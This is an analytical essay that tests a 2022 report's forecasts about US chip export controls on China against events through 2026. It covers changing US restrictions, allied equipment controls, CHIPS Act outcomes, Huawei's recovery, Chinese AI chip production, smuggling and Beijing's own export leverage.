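
In the 2022 report, Shen and Mo made five forecasts that later events can test. They expected Washington to keep adding restrictions, allies to limit their cooperation, and the CHIPS Act to fall short of rebuilding American chipmaking. They also expected Chinese industry to suffer in the short term but come out stronger. Four years may be too soon to judge that last forecast, since they gave no date for it.

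### Would Washington keep adding restrictions?

For two and a half years after October 2022, the United States kept tightening its chip export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the 2022 limits. In December 2024 it put 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List and restricted the stacked memory that AI chips need. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after the 2023 rules.

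The administration then changed course, letting Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025 and, in December, the far more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers. Each customer could buy up to 75,000, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The first H200s reached China in August 2026, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

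Shen and Mo's account of compulsive US restriction cannot explain why the US government allows one of the best American chips to be sold to China and takes a share of the proceeds.

Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026. Earlier controls mainly restricted where chips could be shipped, so a Chinese company that could not import them could still rent them in a data centre abroad. On 15 November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule restricting this remote access. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned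 buyers, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that advises businesses on China, calls the November rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The forecast of more restrictions was therefore right over the four years, but anyone who relied on it in 2025 would have misjudged the following year.

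### Would the allies hold back?

Japan and the Netherlands gave Washington more than Shen and Mo expected. Japan had refused American requests in 2022, but in July 2023 it began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government did the same that September for ASML's newer immersion machines, which print fine circuits by shining light through a film of water. It extended the requirement to two older models in 2024.

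The allies still protected part of their trade. ASML could keep selling less advanced machines, and Chinese customers bought so many that they accounted for nearly half of its machine sales in the first half of 2024. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands and left them to apply their own controls.

Economists have tried to measure how much such cooperation matters. Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, describes a working paper in which Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão combine American licensing data with a model of international trade. They estimate that coordinated controls cut the target's imports substantially more than American controls alone. Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, cites a European Commission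 study of what happens without coordination. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent, and suppliers elsewhere took over much of the business. Klement concludes that the bans failed, but total imports are a poor measure of whether China obtained the few advanced machines that the allies had agreed to withhold.

Shen and Mo were right that allied companies would keep selling to China where they could, but they underestimated how far allied governments would go in restricting sales of the equipment that China found hardest to replace.

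### Did the CHIPS Act rebuild American manufacturing?

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, and Intel started production there with its most advanced process in 2025. TSMC's federal grant of $6.6 billion was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona, and in March 2025 it raised that plan to $165 billion. A modest subsidy can evidently accompany a much larger private investment, which Shen and Mo doubted. But the AI boom and Trump's tariff threats also gave TSMC reasons to build, so the investment wasn't due to the Act alone.

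Other projects went badly. Intel's factories in Ohio, due to open in 2025, were delayed until 2030 or later, and in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company, paid for partly with its remaining grants. The American chip industry's association, which had lobbied for the subsidies, forecast in 2024 that the US share of world chipmaking capacity would rise only from 10 per cent in 2022 to 14 per cent in 2032.

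American factories also still depend on Asian ones. When TSMC made the first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in Arizona in October 2025, it needed its plants in Taiwan to package them. The H200s meant for China come from Taiwan too. Production has largely stayed where it was, as Shen and Mo predicted. But the United States now makes some of the world's most advanced chips, so their doubts about the Act look too strong.

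### How badly did the controls hurt Chinese companies?

Huawei's worst losses came before Shen and Mo wrote. By the second quarter of 2022, its chip design unit, HiSilicon, had no measurable share of the global smartphone chip market. Their forecast of "real obstacles" therefore partly described harm they could already see. The figures in this table come from ITIF's 2025 study.

| Huawei's market share | Before the main restrictions took effect | Lowest point | Latest figure |
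|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, worldwide | 20% (2019) | almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphones, China | 38% (2020) | about 5% (2021) | about 18% (April 2025) |
| Smartphone chips, worldwide | 16% (2020) | 0% (2022) | 4% (early 2025) |
| Telecom equipment, worldwide | 29% (2018) | not given | 31% (2024) |

The phone figures somewhat exaggerate the damage, because Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor, to a partly state-backed group in 2020 so that Honor could keep buying foreign chips. Still, Huawei's revenue in 2024 was below its 2020 level, and the company depended much more on its home market, which supplied 71 per cent of sales.

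Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) looked well beyond Huawei in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms before and after they were added to the Entity List with unlisted firms. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, and most of the effects lasted. It did not significantly change solvency, so the typical firm shrank but survived. These figures may overstate the losses, because the data don't show whether a listed firm moved business to a new sister company. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and they wrote the paper to inform how officials use the list.

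The harm since the first broad controls in October 2022 is clearest in computing power. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have six or seven times as much AI computing capacity in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, and twelve times as much if Washington strictly enforces its controls. The harm would then have lasted five years, which is long for something described as "short term".

China's AI models have been set back less than its computing supply. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones. But these models are weak evidence of Chinese progress in chips, because their developers have used a great deal of American hardware. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023.

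### Has the Chinese chip industry become stronger?

The best-known evidence for Shen and Mo's most ambitious forecast is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, released in August 2023, less than a year after the October controls. HiSilicon designed the phone's 7-nanometre processor, and SMIC made it in China. Sceptics in 2022 had questioned whether SMIC could produce such chips in quantity, and the phone showed that it could. But Huawei had sold its first 7-nanometre phone chip in 2018 and a 5-nanometre one in 2020, both made by TSMC, so the Mate 60 Pro put it back in the business with a less advanced chip than the one it had lost.

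ITIF argues that the controls backfired more broadly. Huawei developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS, now on more than a billion devices, and says it replaced over 13,000 components. It spent about 20 per cent of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023. ITIF also estimates that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024. Huawei had spent about a third of its operating costs on American suppliers, and ITIF assumed that this share fell to 15 per cent. Nobody outside government and the companies can check the estimate, because the licence figures are secret.

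The study sets a low bar for Huawei, because it tests whether the United States succeeded in killing the company. Washington could fail to kill Huawei and still deprive it of years of growth. Chinese state buyers also contributed much to the rise in its share of telecom equipment. China Mobile, for instance, awarded Huawei 60 per cent of its 5G base station contracts in 2021. ITIF's supporters include corporations, as its president discloses in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro 2026). The think tank has opposed broad controls since at least 2020.

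Lost sales would matter most if they left American companies with less to spend on research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and statements to investors at the 30 companies in a leading American index of chip stocks, and found no effect on innovation. But these are some of the industry's most successful firms, and the AI boom may have hidden losses that smaller suppliers felt.

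In AI chips, which the 2022 controls targeted most directly, China has better products than before but too few of them. ITIF cites an expectation that Huawei's Ascend 910D would match Nvidia's H100, first sold in 2022, at 60 to 70 per cent of the price. It also cites less favourable estimates and doubts that Huawei can soon meet Chinese demand. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though as the official in charge of the controls he had an interest in giving a low number. Some earlier Ascend processors were not wholly Chinese. In 2024 researchers opened one and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei.

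Progress in equipment will largely decide how many chips China can make. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a growing market share for Chinese toolmakers and wider use of Chinese AI processors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if Washington enforces its controls strictly, the American lead in computing power in 2030 could be seventeenfold or only fivefold, depending on how fast Chinese production grows.

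### Did American pressure cause the progress?

Chinese chipmakers have grown, but that doesn't show that American pressure caused the growth. Replacing foreign chips was already official Chinese policy when Washington began its new series of chip controls in 2018, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out.

Huawei's history shows the difficulty. According to ITIF, the company had been preparing for American restrictions since a critical congressional report in 2012, and it more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020. That spending grew more slowly after the restrictions. It rose as a share of revenue, but partly because revenue had fallen. Huawei also received about $30 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments to acquire and build chip plants, and no one can say how much of that it would have received without the sanctions.

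Comparisons between companies give better evidence. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers which find that Chinese firms did more research and filed more patents after being added to the Entity List. They also cite a study of a 2007 US rule that restricted exports with possible military uses. Chinese firms that had imported the affected goods raised research spending by roughly half. These results support the first step of Shen and Mo's argument, that a ban gives companies a motive to develop their own technology. But a firm can spend more on research and file many patents without matching a foreign rival. A firm that loses 58 per cent of its revenue will also find research harder to pay for.

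A widely shared story from September 2026 is much weaker evidence. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relied on a *South China Morning Post* report of data from Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, which had classified 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 newcomers worked on technologies for which China depends on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. But Chinese regulators steer share listings towards favoured industries, and the data don't show what caused the change. They also don't support TechRadar's suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware.

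### What happened when American chips came back?

The return of Nvidia's chips to China was a partial test of whether Chinese products had become good enough that customers had little reason to buy American ones. In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, the first of them for three internet companies. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, the buyers then pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which feared that large imports would weaken domestic chipmakers. The same had happened with the H20, which Chinese technology companies reportedly could not buy after September 2025.

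AsiaOne reported that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. BIS had estimated that Huawei could make at most a third of that number in all of 2025. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

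Chinese customers apparently still wanted American chips, but their government stopped them from buying them. Shen and Mo were right about China's political will, which held even when it left Chinese AI companies short of computing power. But Beijing, as well as Washington, was now shutting American companies out of the Chinese market. A government willing to keep out the H200 might eventually have restricted Nvidia even without American controls, but years of sudden bans had given it good reason to distrust American supplies.

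Smuggling is evidence of the same demand. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including servers and cooling, that is very roughly a million chips.

Some of their evidence is public. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the first destination and China records where the goods were made, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Ordinary servers are legal to sell, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI hardware. On this basis, they estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

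The customs data make large-scale smuggling hard to doubt, but they aren't enough to establish the figure of 1.5 gigawatts, for which SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources. The firm sells the detailed data to subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't easily check the total. Even a much smaller total would mean that many Chinese AI developers prefer smuggled Nvidia chips to legal Chinese ones.

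### Did Beijing use its own leverage?

Beijing has used access to the Chinese market as leverage, as Shen and Mo advised. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. It has gained more from controlling its own exports. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in April 2025 it did the same for several rare earths. It announced much wider rare earth controls that October. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it. Nothing connects these decisions to the 2022 report, and other Chinese scholars had given similar advice.

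This leverage has limits. The November 2026 rule came out just before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi, when Washington had strong reason to avoid a quarrel. China's commerce ministry warned of possible countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Export restrictions also encourage the other side to find substitutes, as Shen and Mo argued about American restrictions. A study cited by Albertson and colleagues found that China's 2010 rare earth restrictions led to a surge of innovation and exports outside China in the industries that use those metals.
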